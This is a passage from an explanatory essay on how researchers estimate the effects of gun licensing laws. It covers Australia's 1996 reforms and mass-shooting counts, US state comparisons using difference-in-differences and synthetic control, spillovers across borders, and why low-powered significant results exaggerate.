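Kleck argues that at least six of the 13 were "spree" killings, in which the gunman shot a few people in one place, moved on and had time to reload. In one 1987 case, the killer shot two people, then three more somewhere else five days later. Rapid-fire guns give little advantage in such a case, so Kleck sees no reason why banning them would prevent it. Of the other seven, he finds only two in which the killer is known to have used a gun banned by the 1996 agreement. He also points out that ten of the 13 shootings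 had five or six victims, so a threshold of seven deaths would have left three.

His last objection on definitions is that a count of shootings leaves out mass murders by other means. He found none of these between 1979 and 1996, but at least six in the two decades after, three of them by arson. The table shows the results of the same calculation as above for each of his alternatives.

| What counts | 18 years before | 22 years after | Chance if the rate never changed |
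|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more shot dead | 13 | 0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| The same, without sprees | 7 | 0 | 1 in 270 |
| Seven or more shot dead | 3 | 0 | 1 in 11 |
| No spree, and a banned gun | 2 | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| Five or more killed by any means | 13 | 6 | 1 in 29 |

Kleck seems to have missed a case in the fourth row. The man who attacked a shopping centre in Strathfield, Sydney, in 1991 used a semi-automatic rifle. Langmann repeats the argument in a stronger form, stating that the killers in the other five cases used guns the law did not ban, which is wrong for Strathfield.

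Simon Chapman and Alpers replied in *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms halted mass shootings for 22 years* (2018). They accuse Kleck of redefining mass shootings to get rid of the result, and reject the idea that a shooting doesn't count as one if the gunman moves around. They also dispute his claim that single-shot guns would be just as effective for mass shooters. He had based it on 25 American mass shootings, in 19 of which the gunman averaged more than four seconds per shot.

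Each side has a point, because the right definition depends on which part of the law is under review. Kleck's filters make sense for judging the ban on rapid-fire guns but not for judging licensing, since a man who reloads between victims still had to get a gun, and a licensing officer might have refused him. For licensing, the count of 13 is closer to right. The figure for all mass murders is also relevant, because a killer who can't get a gun may turn to fire. Kleck doesn't claim that the gun laws caused the six later murders by other means, and six events are too few to show whether they did.

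Definitions can also change between sources. Chapman (2026), in *"Decent law abiding shooters" pose no public risk. Oh wait …*, describes the same 13 shootings as ones in which "four or more" people died, and says there have been two since. But gunmen killed exactly four people in Lockhart in 2014 and in Darwin in 2019, so a four-death threshold gives at least four shootings since 1996 and adds at least one to the earlier total. With 14 before and four after, the chance of such a split if the rate had not changed is about 1 in 1,700.

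### Osmington and Bondi Beach

On 11 May 2018, two months after Chapman and colleagues published their figure online, a man in Osmington, Western Australia, shot dead his wife, his daughter and his four grandchildren. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Only these two shootings since 1996 meet the original five-death definition.

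*The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides* (Duenow and Connelly, 2024) says that Australia had had no mass shootings since the reforms, which overlooks the Osmington shooting.

The calculation changes as follows if the 13 earlier shootings stay on the list:

| Counting up to | Shootings after Port Arthur | Chance of so few if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 0 in 22 years | 1 in 32,000 |
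| Osmington, May 2018 | 1 in 22 years | 1 in 4,000 |
| Just before Bondi | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 38,000 |
| Bondi, December 2025 | 2 in 30 years | 1 in 7,700 |

The Osmington shooting made the evidence eight times weaker in a day. After seven and a half years without another such shooting, the evidence was stronger than it had been before Osmington, but the Bondi shooting then weakened it again. Such jumps are normal when the whole data set is 15 events.

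The estimated size of the fall is steadier. The rate fell by about 90 per cent, from 0.72 a year to 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 60 to 99 per cent. This interval assumes independent events and a fair start date, so the true uncertainty is larger. In January 2026 a gunman in Lake Cargelligo, New South Wales, killed three people, one of them pregnant. The shooting meets a four-death threshold only if one counts the unborn child.

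The Australian government announced a new national gun buyback five days after the Bondi attack, so this programme also follows a massacre. If mass shootings continue at a rate of two in 30 years, a buyback with no effect has about an even chance of being followed by ten years without one. Excluding that rate by the rule of three would take about 45 years without a mass shooting.

### Homicide, suicide and other countries

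Ordinary gun deaths are common enough for better statistics. Chapman, Alpers and Michael Jones found in *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013* that gun deaths fell by 3 per cent a year before the reforms and by 4.9 per cent a year afterwards. But suicides and homicides by other means went from rising by 2.1 per cent a year to falling by 1.4 per cent a year, which was a larger change. Something other than gun law was evidently reducing violent deaths, and Chapman and his colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the reforms had contributed.

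Kleck thinks they should have concluded from this that the reforms probably had no effect on these deaths. That goes a little too far, because the influences on hanging and on shooting need not change together. Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, projected earlier trends forward and found that gun suicide was the only kind of death the reforms might have influenced.

Bartos and colleagues tried to get around the problem by comparing Australia with a mix of 28 other countries, weighted to match Australia's death rates before the reforms. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) report in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* that Australia's homicide rate fell significantly below that of the mix after 1996, while its suicide rate did not. Bartos and colleagues also checked road deaths, which gun laws should not affect, and found no change.

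That check makes a general improvement in safety or medical care a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out another cause that affected only violence. According to figures Kleck cites, the guns banned in 1996 were used in only about a tenth of Australian homicides in the 1990s, excluding Port Arthur, so it's hard to see how removing them would cause a large fall in homicide overall.

Duenow and Connelly used the same method on data that separate gun deaths from other deaths. They estimate that the reforms prevented about 35 gun homicides and 77 gun suicides a year at Australia's present population, partly offset by additional deaths from other methods. Spain makes up 82 per cent of their comparison for gun homicide, but removing it barely changed the result. Because they averaged gun homicides over five years to keep massacres from distorting the trend, their study provides little evidence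 about mass shootings.

Langmann considers a 2018 study by Gilmour and colleagues the most valid, because it allowed for other influences on violence. That study found no effect on gun suicide or gun homicide in any group. Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the whole literature for RAND in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. They judge that the strongest evidence is consistent with fewer gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but note that all of these were already declining before 1996.

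Kleck prefers a simpler comparison with New Zealand, which introduced no major gun controls after 1996 yet had no mass shooting for two decades after February 1997. Chapman objects that one hand-picked country is weak evidence, and New Zealand's small population supports his objection. It has about a fifth as many people as Australia, so even at Australia's old rate per person, we would expect only about three mass shootings there in 20 years. The period without mass shootings ended in March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch.

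### Which part of the law would deserve the credit

Even if the reforms caused the whole fall in mass shootings, that would not show that licensing works. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, report that within about a year the governments introduced bans, a buyback, and new rules on licensing, registration, storage and training. Buyers also had to wait 28 days, and self-defence no longer counted as a reason to own a gun. One country with one start date gives only one before-and-after difference, and no statistical method can use that to separate the effects of half a dozen measures.

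Chapman accepts this, arguing that the provisions reinforced one another and that no defensible analysis can separate them. That may be true, but then a government that wants to copy only the licensing system has no estimate of what that system would achieve. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* warns against combining many gun laws into one broad index, because the index hides the different ways the laws might work.

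Surveys of gun ownership offer less direct evidence. If the reforms worked by leaving fewer households with guns, ownership should have fallen faster after 1996. In surveys that Kleck cites, the share of households with a gun was 20.1 per cent in 1989, 16.0 in 1992, 8.7 in 2000 and 6.2 in 2005. In proportional terms, ownership fell by about 7 per cent a year throughout. Kleck concludes that the reforms may even have slowed the decline, but this relies on a straight line through the first two figures, which would put ownership at zero in 2003. The reforms changed which guns people owned but had little visible effect on how many households had one.

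Some places also had licensing already. Queensland had required owners of long guns to hold a police licence since 1990, and a man in Hillcrest, Queensland, still shot six relatives dead in January 1996. Just after Port Arthur, Alpers (1996) surveyed ten years of mass gun killings in *Most Mass Gun Killers are Licensed Gun Owners with No Mental History* and found that two-thirds of the killers held licences. Most had no record of violence or mental illness that an official could have found.

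The later cases look similar. One of the Bondi attackers held a licence and six legal, registered guns, which he shared with his unlicensed son. The grandfather at Osmington reportedly held a licence too. These cases show that licensing can fail to stop a mass killer, and that officials who screen only the applicant may miss the person who will use the gun. They can't show how often licensing succeeds, because we can't observe the massacres that refused applicants would have committed.

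Registration is an even less likely explanation for the fall. It was part of the 1996 agreement, but Chapman, who supports it, complains that Australia still had no working national system 30 years later.

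## Comparing places that changed the law with places that did not

Australia changed its gun laws in every state at about the same time, so researchers had to look abroad for a comparison. In the United States, they can compare states, because each state decides whether people need a licence from the police before they buy a handgun. Connecticut introduced that requirement in 1995 and Maryland in 2013. Missouri dropped it in 2007, and most states have never had it. Researchers can use states whose rules stayed the same to estimate what would have happened without the change in a state that changed them.

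### Difference-in-differences

Before Missouri repealed its handgun licensing law, anyone buying a handgun there had to apply to the local sheriff, even if the seller was a neighbour. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital admissions for gunshot injuries in Missouri with those in nine states that required handgun licences throughout the study period, 2000 to 2016.

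| Admissions per 100,000 people | Before the repeal | After the repeal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 1.537 | 1.732 | +0.195 |
| Nine states that kept licences | 0.765 | 0.724 | −0.041 |

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in the comparison states from the change in Missouri:

*effect = 0.195 − (−0.041) = 0.236*

By this estimate, Missouri's rate without the repeal would have been 1.732 − 0.236 = 1.496, so the repeal raised admissions by about 16 per cent. Doucette and colleagues used a more elaborate method and estimated a larger increase.

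Missouri had about twice as many admissions per person as the other states, but a permanent difference does not bias the estimate, because the method compares each group only with its own past. A recession that affects both groups equally does not bias it either. But if a gang war had broken out in St Louis in 2008, its victims would have counted as an effect of the repeal.

The result therefore depends on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the repeal, Missouri's rate would have changed by the same amount as the rate in the comparison states. Nobody can check this for the years after 2007. It is also unclear whether "the same amount" should mean the same absolute change or the same percentage change. The comparison states' rate fell by 0.041, or 5.4 per cent. If Missouri's rate would also have fallen by 5.4 per cent, the estimated effect of the repeal is 19 per cent instead of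 16. When two places start from different levels and their rates change, the changes cannot be equal in both absolute and percentage terms.

Researchers can at least check whether the trends were parallel before the law. In an *event study*, they estimate a separate difference for each year before and after the change, and the differences for the earlier years should be close to zero. *Estimating the Effect of US Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide* (2024) applies this check to an analysis by Moody and Lott, who had claimed that homicide falls when states make it easier to carry a concealed gun. Their model failed the check, and their results also changed substantially when a few observations were left out. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because yearly rates in small states vary so much that a real divergence can go unnoticed, and because some new influence may begin in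 the same year as the law.

### Many states and many start dates

A gang war in one city matters less if many states adopt a law in different years. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, extended the two-by-two comparison to 48 states over the 47 years from 1976 to 2022, or 2,256 yearly rates. The equation was roughly

*log of homicide rate = effect of the law + state's usual level + national level that year + other factors + error*

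Siegel used the logarithm, so he assumed parallel trends in percentage terms. He counted each law from the second year after it passed, to give it time to work, and adjusted for poverty, alcohol consumption, imprisonment and several other factors, including three other kinds of gun law.

Seven states introduced permits for all guns during the period. Siegel estimates that gun homicide was 18.3 per cent lower with such a law (95 per cent interval from 32.0 to 1.9 per cent lower). States that only required a background check at the point of sale had no clear reduction. The estimate for them was a 3.7 per cent rise (interval from a 5.3 per cent fall to a 13.6 per cent rise). Siegel suggests that permits work better because applicants generally have to deal with the police in person, and because officials search state records as well as federal ones.

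As a check, he ran the same analysis on homicides without guns and found no significant change. But the interval for that estimate ran from a 14.4 per cent fall to a 6.6 per cent rise, so he could easily have missed a general decline in violence unrelated to permits.

Siegel warns that causation might run the other way, because states may be more willing to pass a permit law when gun homicide is already low or falling. His difference-in-differences equation allows each state only one level before the law and one after it, so a steady decline that began before the law can appear as an effect of the law. Siegel says the method gives some protection because a rate that fell at the same pace before and after the law would show no effect, but that is not true of this equation. Suppose gun homicide in one state falls by two percentage points a year relative to the rest of the country for twenty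 years, and a permit law with no effect begins halfway through. The average for the last ten years is 20 points below the average for the first ten, and the equation alone attributes all 20 to the law. Siegel's correction for similarities between neighbouring years would probably reduce this error but not remove it. He reports that gun homicide was moving somewhat differently from the rest of the country in half of the adopting states just before they introduced permits.

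Different start dates can also hide the effect of a law whose benefit grows over time. Suppose a permit law prevents one death in its first year, two in its second, and one more each year after that. State A adopts it in 2000 and state B in 2010. Between 2009 and 2011, the number of deaths prevented per year rises by two in both states, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B finds no effect. Standard equations of this kind include some comparisons with earlier adopters. These comparisons probably have little influence on Siegel's result, because most of his states never required permits for all guns.

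Midwife licensing provides stronger evidence from the same design. In 1900, American women usually gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife, and most states let anyone work as a midwife. Over the next 40 years, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared death rates across states and years and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births early in the century, so licensing prevented roughly 50 of those deaths.

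There are good reasons to trust this result more than the gun studies. One person had sole responsibility for each birth, so there were few steps between the licence and the death rate. Maternal deaths were also common, with at least 14,000 a year among more than two million births, which makes a 7 per cent change much easier to detect. The result held when Anderson and colleagues let each state have its own trend, which deals with the kind of steady decline that could mislead Siegel. They also checked deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which should have fallen too if hygiene was simply improving in the states that licensed midwives. They found no sign that better hygiene explained the fall in maternal deaths.

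The size of the effect is plausible for the early years. Doctors attended about half of births in 1900. If all the benefit went to women who used midwives, and their births were about as dangerous as the rest, a 7.5 per cent overall fall means a 15 per cent fall among them. By 1935 midwives attended only 11 to 13 per cent of births, and the same overall fall would have required a drop of about 60 per cent among their patients. Most of the benefit probably came earlier, or licensing also worked in some other way.

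The 7 to 8 per cent estimate is an average over very different laws. Mississippi judged applicants on qualities such as character and cleanliness, while California required them to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam. Some of the comparison states also had rules. North Carolina, for example, did not license midwives until 1935 but already required them to wash their hands before touching a patient. The estimate may therefore understate the effect of licensing compared with no rules at all.

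### Synthetic control and the placebo test

Few licensing laws have as many as 22 adopters. If only one place changes its law, the result depends heavily on which places it is compared with, and the average of all other places may be a poor match. *Synthetic control* replaces that average with a weighted mix of those places. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003, in a study of the economic costs of conflict in the Basque Country.

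To apply it to the fictional boating country, a researcher first chooses a pool of places that did not license boat hire. Suppose there are only two, Northland and Southland. A computer then searches for the weights that bring the mix closest to the boating country before the law. Here they are 60 per cent Northland and 40 per cent Southland:

| Accidents per million trips | Northland | Southland | Mix | Boating country |
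|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the law | 80 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| One year before | 76 | 126 | 96 | 96 |
| One year after | 70 | 120 | 90 | 75 |

The estimated effect is the gap after the law, 75 − 90 = −15.

In the basic method, no weight can be negative and the weights must add up to one. A mix therefore can't have a higher rate than the worst place in the pool, so it can't match a country whose rate is higher than all of theirs. Researchers measure the fit by the typical size of the gap between the mix and the country before the law. A close fit over twenty years is reassuring, because a mix that followed the country through booms and recessions probably responds to the same influences. The two-year fit in the table would prove very little, because with enough places in the pool, some mix will match a short series by luck.

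Even a useless law will leave some gap, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. In a *placebo test*, the researcher pretends that each comparison place changed its law in the same year, builds a mix for it and measures the gap afterwards. These places didn't change their laws, so their gaps show how far a place and its mix usually drift apart. The p-value is

*p = number of gaps at least as large as the real one, counting the real one ÷ (comparison places + 1)*

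When a place that changed the law is compared with nine that did not, there are ten gaps. If its gap is the largest, p = 1/10, which is the smallest value possible however many lives the law saved. Reaching the usual 5 per cent threshold requires at least 19 comparison places, and reaching 1 per cent requires at least 99, about twice the number of American states.

The pool often shrinks further, because researchers should drop any place whose mix fits it badly. A large gap after the pretend date means little if the gap was already large before it. Bhatt, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with 13 comparison states in *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult*, their study of youth suicide after Missouri's repeal. They estimate that the repeal raised gun suicide among people aged 19 to 24 by 21.8 per cent, but only six comparison states fit well enough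 for the placebo test. None of the six had a larger change than Missouri, so p was 1/7, or about 14 per cent. For gun suicide at ages 14 to 18, only three comparison states were left, so the smallest possible p was 1/4.

### Connecticut's handgun permits

Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in October 1995. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, built a synthetic Connecticut from states without such a law. They estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40 per cent over its first ten years and found no evidence that other homicides fell.

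Five years later, McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2017 in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, and estimated a 27.8 per cent fall in gun homicide. This was lower than the first estimate, perhaps because the effect faded or because chance had made the first ten years look unusually good. The second study is not an independent check on the first, because it covers the same state and three researchers worked on both.

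Most criticism of the 40 per cent figure concerns the mix of states Connecticut was compared with. According to the American state and local government magazine Governing, the mix consisted of Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Nevada, Maryland and California. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, cites a Washington Post report that it was "mostly Rhode Island". Rhode Island has only about a million people, so its homicide rate can change a lot by chance. A run of bad years there would raise the rate expected for Connecticut without the permit law and make the law look more effective.

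Gelman (2015), in *Michael LaCour in 20 years*, quotes a different objection from a critic named Delaney. Connecticut has close ties to New York City, where homicides fell from 1,177 in 1995 to 539 in 2005, while the totals in Rhode Island, New Hampshire and Maryland seemed to change much less. If whatever reduced violence in New York also reduced it in Connecticut's cities, Rudolph and colleagues would have credited the permit law with a decline that would have happened without it. Their result for homicides without guns only partly answers this objection, because a decline in drug and gang violence would mainly reduce shootings.

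New York State might have been a better match for Connecticut, but Rudolph and colleagues couldn't use it because it already licensed handgun buyers. They couldn't use Massachusetts or New Jersey for the same reason. Comparing Connecticut with states that had had the same law for years would show the effect of Connecticut's law only if the older laws had stopped having new effects. Excluding those states avoids this problem, but it also removes some of the places most similar to Connecticut. In *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), the NSSF, the trade association of the American firearms industry, accuses the researchers of cherry-picking years. When the analysis was extended to 2017, the estimate shrank by about a third but was still substantial, which largely answers that charge.

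In their review of synthetic control studies of gun laws, Degli Esposti and colleagues call the evidence for purchase permits compelling. All four permit studies they found examine Connecticut's adoption of a permit law, Missouri's repeal of one, or both, so the evidence comes from only two changes in the law. RAND has criticised the use of single-state studies.

### Maryland, Missouri and Michigan

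Doucette and colleagues added two states. Maryland introduced handgun licences in 2013. Michigan repealed its licence requirement for purchases from dealers in 2012 but kept it for private sales. For all three states they used an augmented form of synthetic control, which uses a regression to correct for an imperfect match and allows negative weights. The second column below gives the simple difference-in-differences result from their averages. "Error before the law" is the typical gap between the state and its mix in the years before the change.

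| | Simple difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Gap after the law | Error before the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, adoption | −39% | −32.3% | −0.497 | 0.167 |
| Missouri, repeal | +16% | +35.7% | +0.456 | 0.262 |
| Michigan, partial repeal | −15% | −6.1% | −0.074 | 0.174 |

Maryland's fall was larger than any of the 38 placebo results, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 2.6 per cent. Missouri's rise was also the largest in its group, but with only nine comparison states the p-value is 1/10. Doucette and colleagues still describe the Missouri result as statistically significant because they rely on a standard error calculated by re-estimating the result with parts of the data left out.

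The Missouri estimate is fragile in other ways. In a typical year before the repeal, the mix already differed from Missouri by 0.262, more than half the size of the supposed effect. North Carolina made up 74 per cent of the mix, and without it the estimate is 0.368 with a standard error of 0.359, which is compatible with anything from a moderate fall in admissions to a very large rise. Missouri's admissions had also started to rise relative to the mix before 2007. Doucette and colleagues point out that the state loosened its rules on carrying concealed guns in 2004, and that they can't separate the effects of the two changes. McCourt and colleagues estimate from death records that homicides without guns rose by 18.1 per cent after the repeal, which suggests that something else was making Missouri more violent. However, a study that put bounds on such influences still found that the repeal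 raised gun homicide.

Maryland's result looks better statistically, but there are only three years of data after the law, and the state was already drifting downwards relative to its mix of comparison states. The hospital data are also incomplete, because some states don't report admissions and RAND, which compiled the data, estimated the missing figures with a statistical model. The data also leave out people whom hospitals treated without admitting. A 32.3 per cent fall in gunshot admissions is surprising for a period in which homicides in Baltimore, Maryland's largest city, rose from about 210 in 2014 to more than 340 in 2015. It would be worth checking the figure against police counts of shootings before relying on it.

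The margin of error for Michigan runs from a fall of about 27 per cent to a rise of about 15 per cent, so the study found no clear change but can't rule out a harmful one. Doucette and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for a small effect, which is that Michigan dealers still had to run federal background checks and private buyers still needed a licence. In a survey they cite, 87 per cent of gun owners who had bought from a dealer said they had gone through a check, compared with 23 per cent of those who got a gun from a friend or acquaintance. Michigan therefore kept its licence for the sales least likely to involve another check.

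### Hedge funds, where the rule began, ended and returned

Hedge funds are investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and they have traditionally faced fewer rules than funds open to the public. In December 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, ordered many hedge fund managers to register as investment advisers by February 2006. The managers had to fill in a 35-page form about their owners, their conflicts of interest and any past legal trouble. A court struck the rule down in June 2006, and Congress imposed a similar requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

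In *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2008) used the forms from the short period when the rule applied, which they matched to 2,299 of the 4,019 active funds in a commercial database. They labelled a fund a "problem" fund if its managers reported any past legal or regulatory trouble. Problem funds borrowed less on average and had more concentrated ownership. This suggests that lenders and part-owners already knew about the trouble and limited their involvement, so the form gave them little new information.

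Ordinary investors, by contrast, did not seem to respond to a manager's record. Funds with good returns usually attract new money, and investors who knew about the record should have put less into a successful problem fund than into a successful clean one, but Brown and colleagues found no evidence that they did. Either the investors didn't know or they didn't care, and disclosure would help only if they didn't know. The fund data stop in 2006, so they provide little evidence of how investors behaved once they could read the forms.

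This tests only one step in the chain from registration to less fraud. Simply comparing funds that filed with funds that didn't would have been misleading, because the funds that filed had better past returns and more assets, and the rule exempted small funds, some foreign funds and funds that locked up investors' money for at least two years.

*Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg 2019) used all three rule changes to study whether managers behaved differently. Managers who had registered before 2004 are a natural comparison group because their duties changed little. Having three changes also makes coincidence a less likely explanation. If registration works, misreporting should fall when registration is required, rise when the requirement is removed, and fall when it is reinstated. An unrelated influence that was equally likely to raise or lower misreporting at each change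 would produce that pattern one time in eight. The removal is the weakest part of the test because funds that had hired better auditors in 2006 might have kept them after the court's ruling.

Honigsberg concludes in *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure Rules on Hedge Fund Governance* (2019) that the disclosure rules led funds to change how they were run, which reduced misreporting. This is compatible with the findings of Brown and colleagues. A manager who must disclose the fund's auditor may choose a more reputable one, even if few investors read the form.

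### When a law's effects cross the border

Difference-in-differences and synthetic control both assume that a law in one place has no effect on the comparison places. An effect of this kind is a *spillover*, and it enters the result directly:

*measured effect = effect at home − effect on the comparison place*

When boat licensing moved ten accidents across the border, the measured effect was −10 − 10 = −20, twice the effect at home. A gun law could produce the opposite error. If it prevented ten deaths at home and four in the next state by keeping guns out of there too, the measured effect would be −10 − (−4) = −6.

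Guns cross state lines. When police recover a gun at a crime scene, a federal agency can try to trace it to its first sale. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy (2025), in *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States*, report that between 2010 and 2019 an average of 33 per cent of a state's traced crime guns came from other states. One well-known route runs north along the Interstate 95 motorway on the East Coast. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy think the more common problem is that weak laws in neighbouring states undermine a strict law, because criminals who can't buy a gun in their own state get one from a neighbouring state.

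That reduces the law's real effect in the state, so a study that finds a small effect there may be accurate but a poor guide to what a national law could do. Suppose a third of a state's crime guns come from outside, and a permit law removes 30 per cent of those bought within the state. If nothing else changes, the total falls by 20 per cent. But Leo Kahane found in an earlier study that permit laws increased imports of crime guns by 33.5 per cent. With that increase, the total falls by only 9 per cent. A national law that was equally effective everywhere would reduce it by 30 per cent.

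The effect of this movement on deaths is less clear. Ashworth and Kozinetz (2021), in *The mitigating effect of low firearm background check requirements on firearm homicides*, studied 148 large counties in states that required permits or extra background checks, and measured the road distance from each county to the nearest state without such rules. Gun homicide was about 1 per cent lower for each additional ten miles (p = 0.009). They calculate that Cook County, which contains Chicago, would have had about 120 fewer gun homicides over four years if Wisconsin and Indiana had adopted one of these laws.

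The data are too weak to support that calculation. The link with distance was not significant among counties where the rules covered all guns (p = 0.62) or among those where they covered only handguns (p = 0.11). The combined analysis also included six counties in states that required checks only at gun shows. These counties averaged about 380 miles from the nearest state without any of the rules and had the lowest gun homicide rate of any group, so they could account for much of the overall pattern. Ashworth and Kozinetz also cite a study of gun shows that avoids some of these problems by looking at timing. It found that firearm deaths rose in nearby parts of California after shows in Nevada, which did not require checks on private sales at the time.

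Spillovers make it harder to choose comparison places. Neighbouring states usually have the most similar economies and crime trends, but they are also the most likely to be affected by the law. Rhode Island borders Connecticut. Virginia, which supplied 51 per cent of the mix for Maryland, borders Maryland. If Connecticut's permit law drove some illegal gun dealing into Rhode Island, part of the estimated benefit reflects more harm in Rhode Island rather than less in Connecticut. Distant states avoid this problem, but their trends are more likely to have differed even without the law.

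Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy worry that legislators will reject useful laws because neighbouring states' laws hid the benefits. That could happen, but people could use the same argument to excuse any law that failed to show an effect. It is convincing only with separate evidence that people are getting around the law, such as a rise in the share of crime guns from other states after the law takes effect. The right estimate also depends on who is deciding. A single state can't change its neighbours' laws, so it needs to know how well its law works when people can get around it through other states, while Congress would want to know what happens when every state has the same rule.

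## Why studies of the same law disagree, and what bounds can settle

Most researchers who study American gun laws use the same death records, yet they often disagree about a law's effects. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, suspected that the disagreement came largely from the statistical models, so they tested the models on hypothetical laws.

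Averaging the published results wouldn't settle the disagreement. An average cancels out errors when studies draw on separate data, but studies that reuse one set of records differ because the researchers made different assumptions, some of which must be wrong.

### Imaginary laws and real deaths

Schell and colleagues started with the actual number of gun deaths in each state from 1979 to 2014. They picked some states at random and gave each an imaginary law with a random start date. These laws could not have affected anyone, so any effect a model detected was false. In other runs, they raised or lowered the death counts in the chosen states by a known amount and checked whether a model detected the change.

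They tried three effects (more deaths, fewer deaths and no change), three numbers of adopting states (3, 15 and 35) and two speeds (at once or over five years). They created 5,000 datasets for each of the 18 combinations and analysed them in more than 100 ways.

If a law does nothing, a test at the usual 5 per cent level should detect an effect in 5 per cent of datasets. Several common models detected one in 50 per cent or more.

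| Model | False positives |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, weighted by population | 62% |
| The same, with standard errors adjusted for clustering | 20% |
| The same, when only three states adopt the law | 29% |
| The model that Schell and colleagues prefer | 3% |

The main reason is that a state's outcomes are similar from one year to the next, but the standard model treats each year as independent evidence. If a state's outcome happens to drift upwards for a decade after its imaginary law, the model treats the drift as ten pieces of evidence when it is really about one. Adjusting for clustering means treating all the years from one state as related. This helps, but it works properly only when many states adopt the law.

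The preferred model predicts each year's deaths from the year before and attributes to the law only an unexpected change when the law takes effect. It therefore doesn't credit a law with a fall that happened years earlier, as difference-in-differences can. The analyst has to get the start date right, though. A one-year mistake barely affects a comparison of long averages but can ruin this model's estimate, so the model would be hard to use on Canada's gun law, which has half a dozen possible start dates.

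Schell and colleagues then tested whether the models could detect the effect of a simulated law that would change the number of gun deaths by 1,000 a year, or about 3 per cent, if every state had it. Most models detected the effect about 10 per cent of the time, and the preferred model did so 50 per cent of the time at best. Real studies probably do worse, because in the simulation the analyst always knew how quickly the law took effect and states adopted it at random. Researchers can't collect more data to fix this, since the records already cover virtually every gun death in the country.

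A 3 per cent effect may still be worth looking for, since a policy that ended all American mass shootings would save fewer than 1,000 lives a year, as Schell and colleagues point out. But permit laws might have a much larger effect. The later Connecticut study estimated a 27.8 per cent fall in gun homicide, and homicides made up about 40 per cent of gun deaths in this period, so total gun deaths would fall by about 11 per cent. A test with a 10 per cent chance of detecting a 3 per cent fall has roughly a 70 per cent chance of detecting an 11 per cent fall. If permit laws work that well, the simulation understates the chance of detecting their effect. However, studies with low power also produce large estimates when the true effect is small.

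### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose a law really reduces gun deaths by 3 per cent. A study's estimate will differ from 3 by chance, and the *standard error* measures the typical size of that difference. At the 5 per cent level, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The table shows what happens as the standard error grows. All figures except the chances and shares are in percentage points.

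| Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 78% | 3.4 | almost none |
| 4.6 | 9.0 | 10% | 11 | 4.5% |
| 9.2 | 18.0 | 6% | 22 | 18% |

In the second row, a study that estimates the 3-point fall exactly right can't be significant, because significance requires a change of at least 9 points. A study reaches significance only if chance error makes the estimated fall at least six points too large, so that the law looks at least three times as effective as it is, or moves the estimate at least twelve points the other way, so that a law that saves lives appears to increase deaths.

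The simulation produced the same pattern. With three adopting states and a five-year phase-in, 18 per cent of the preferred model's significant results had the wrong sign, and for other models the share was as high as 37 per cent. With 35 adopting states, the preferred model's share was well below 1 per cent. Essentially all the significant estimates were larger than the true effect. If journals prefer to publish significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

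Schell and colleagues advise against significance tests until about 20 states have adopted a law. Even if a law caused 5,000 extra deaths over a decade in 25 states, the tests would probably not detect a significant effect.

### How much analysts can choose

Schell and colleagues think, based on the methods in published studies, that the real rate of false positives may be closer to one in six than one in twenty. At that rate, a paper that reports 30 tests of a law that had no effect would contain five false positives on average, instead of one or two. Papers with this many tests are common, because researchers often repeat an analysis by age, sex and race.

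Researchers also have to choose a start date, background factors, a way to weight the states, and which laws to count as the same. If they give every state equal weight, a death in Wyoming has nearly 100 times as much influence as a death in California. Siegel counted permit laws that covered all guns, while Doucette and colleagues studied permits for handguns, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from studying different laws. These choices can bias the results even if nobody cheats, because someone who tries several reasonable versions and keeps the most sensible-looking one will tend to keep a version that confirms what they expected.

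The usual remedy is to publish many versions of the analysis and show that they agree, as Linteau and Blais did with their 93 equations for Quebec. Schell and colleagues think this can create false confidence, because 100 versions can all have standard errors that are too small. They would rather test the candidate models on imaginary laws first, choose the best one, and ignore the others' results.

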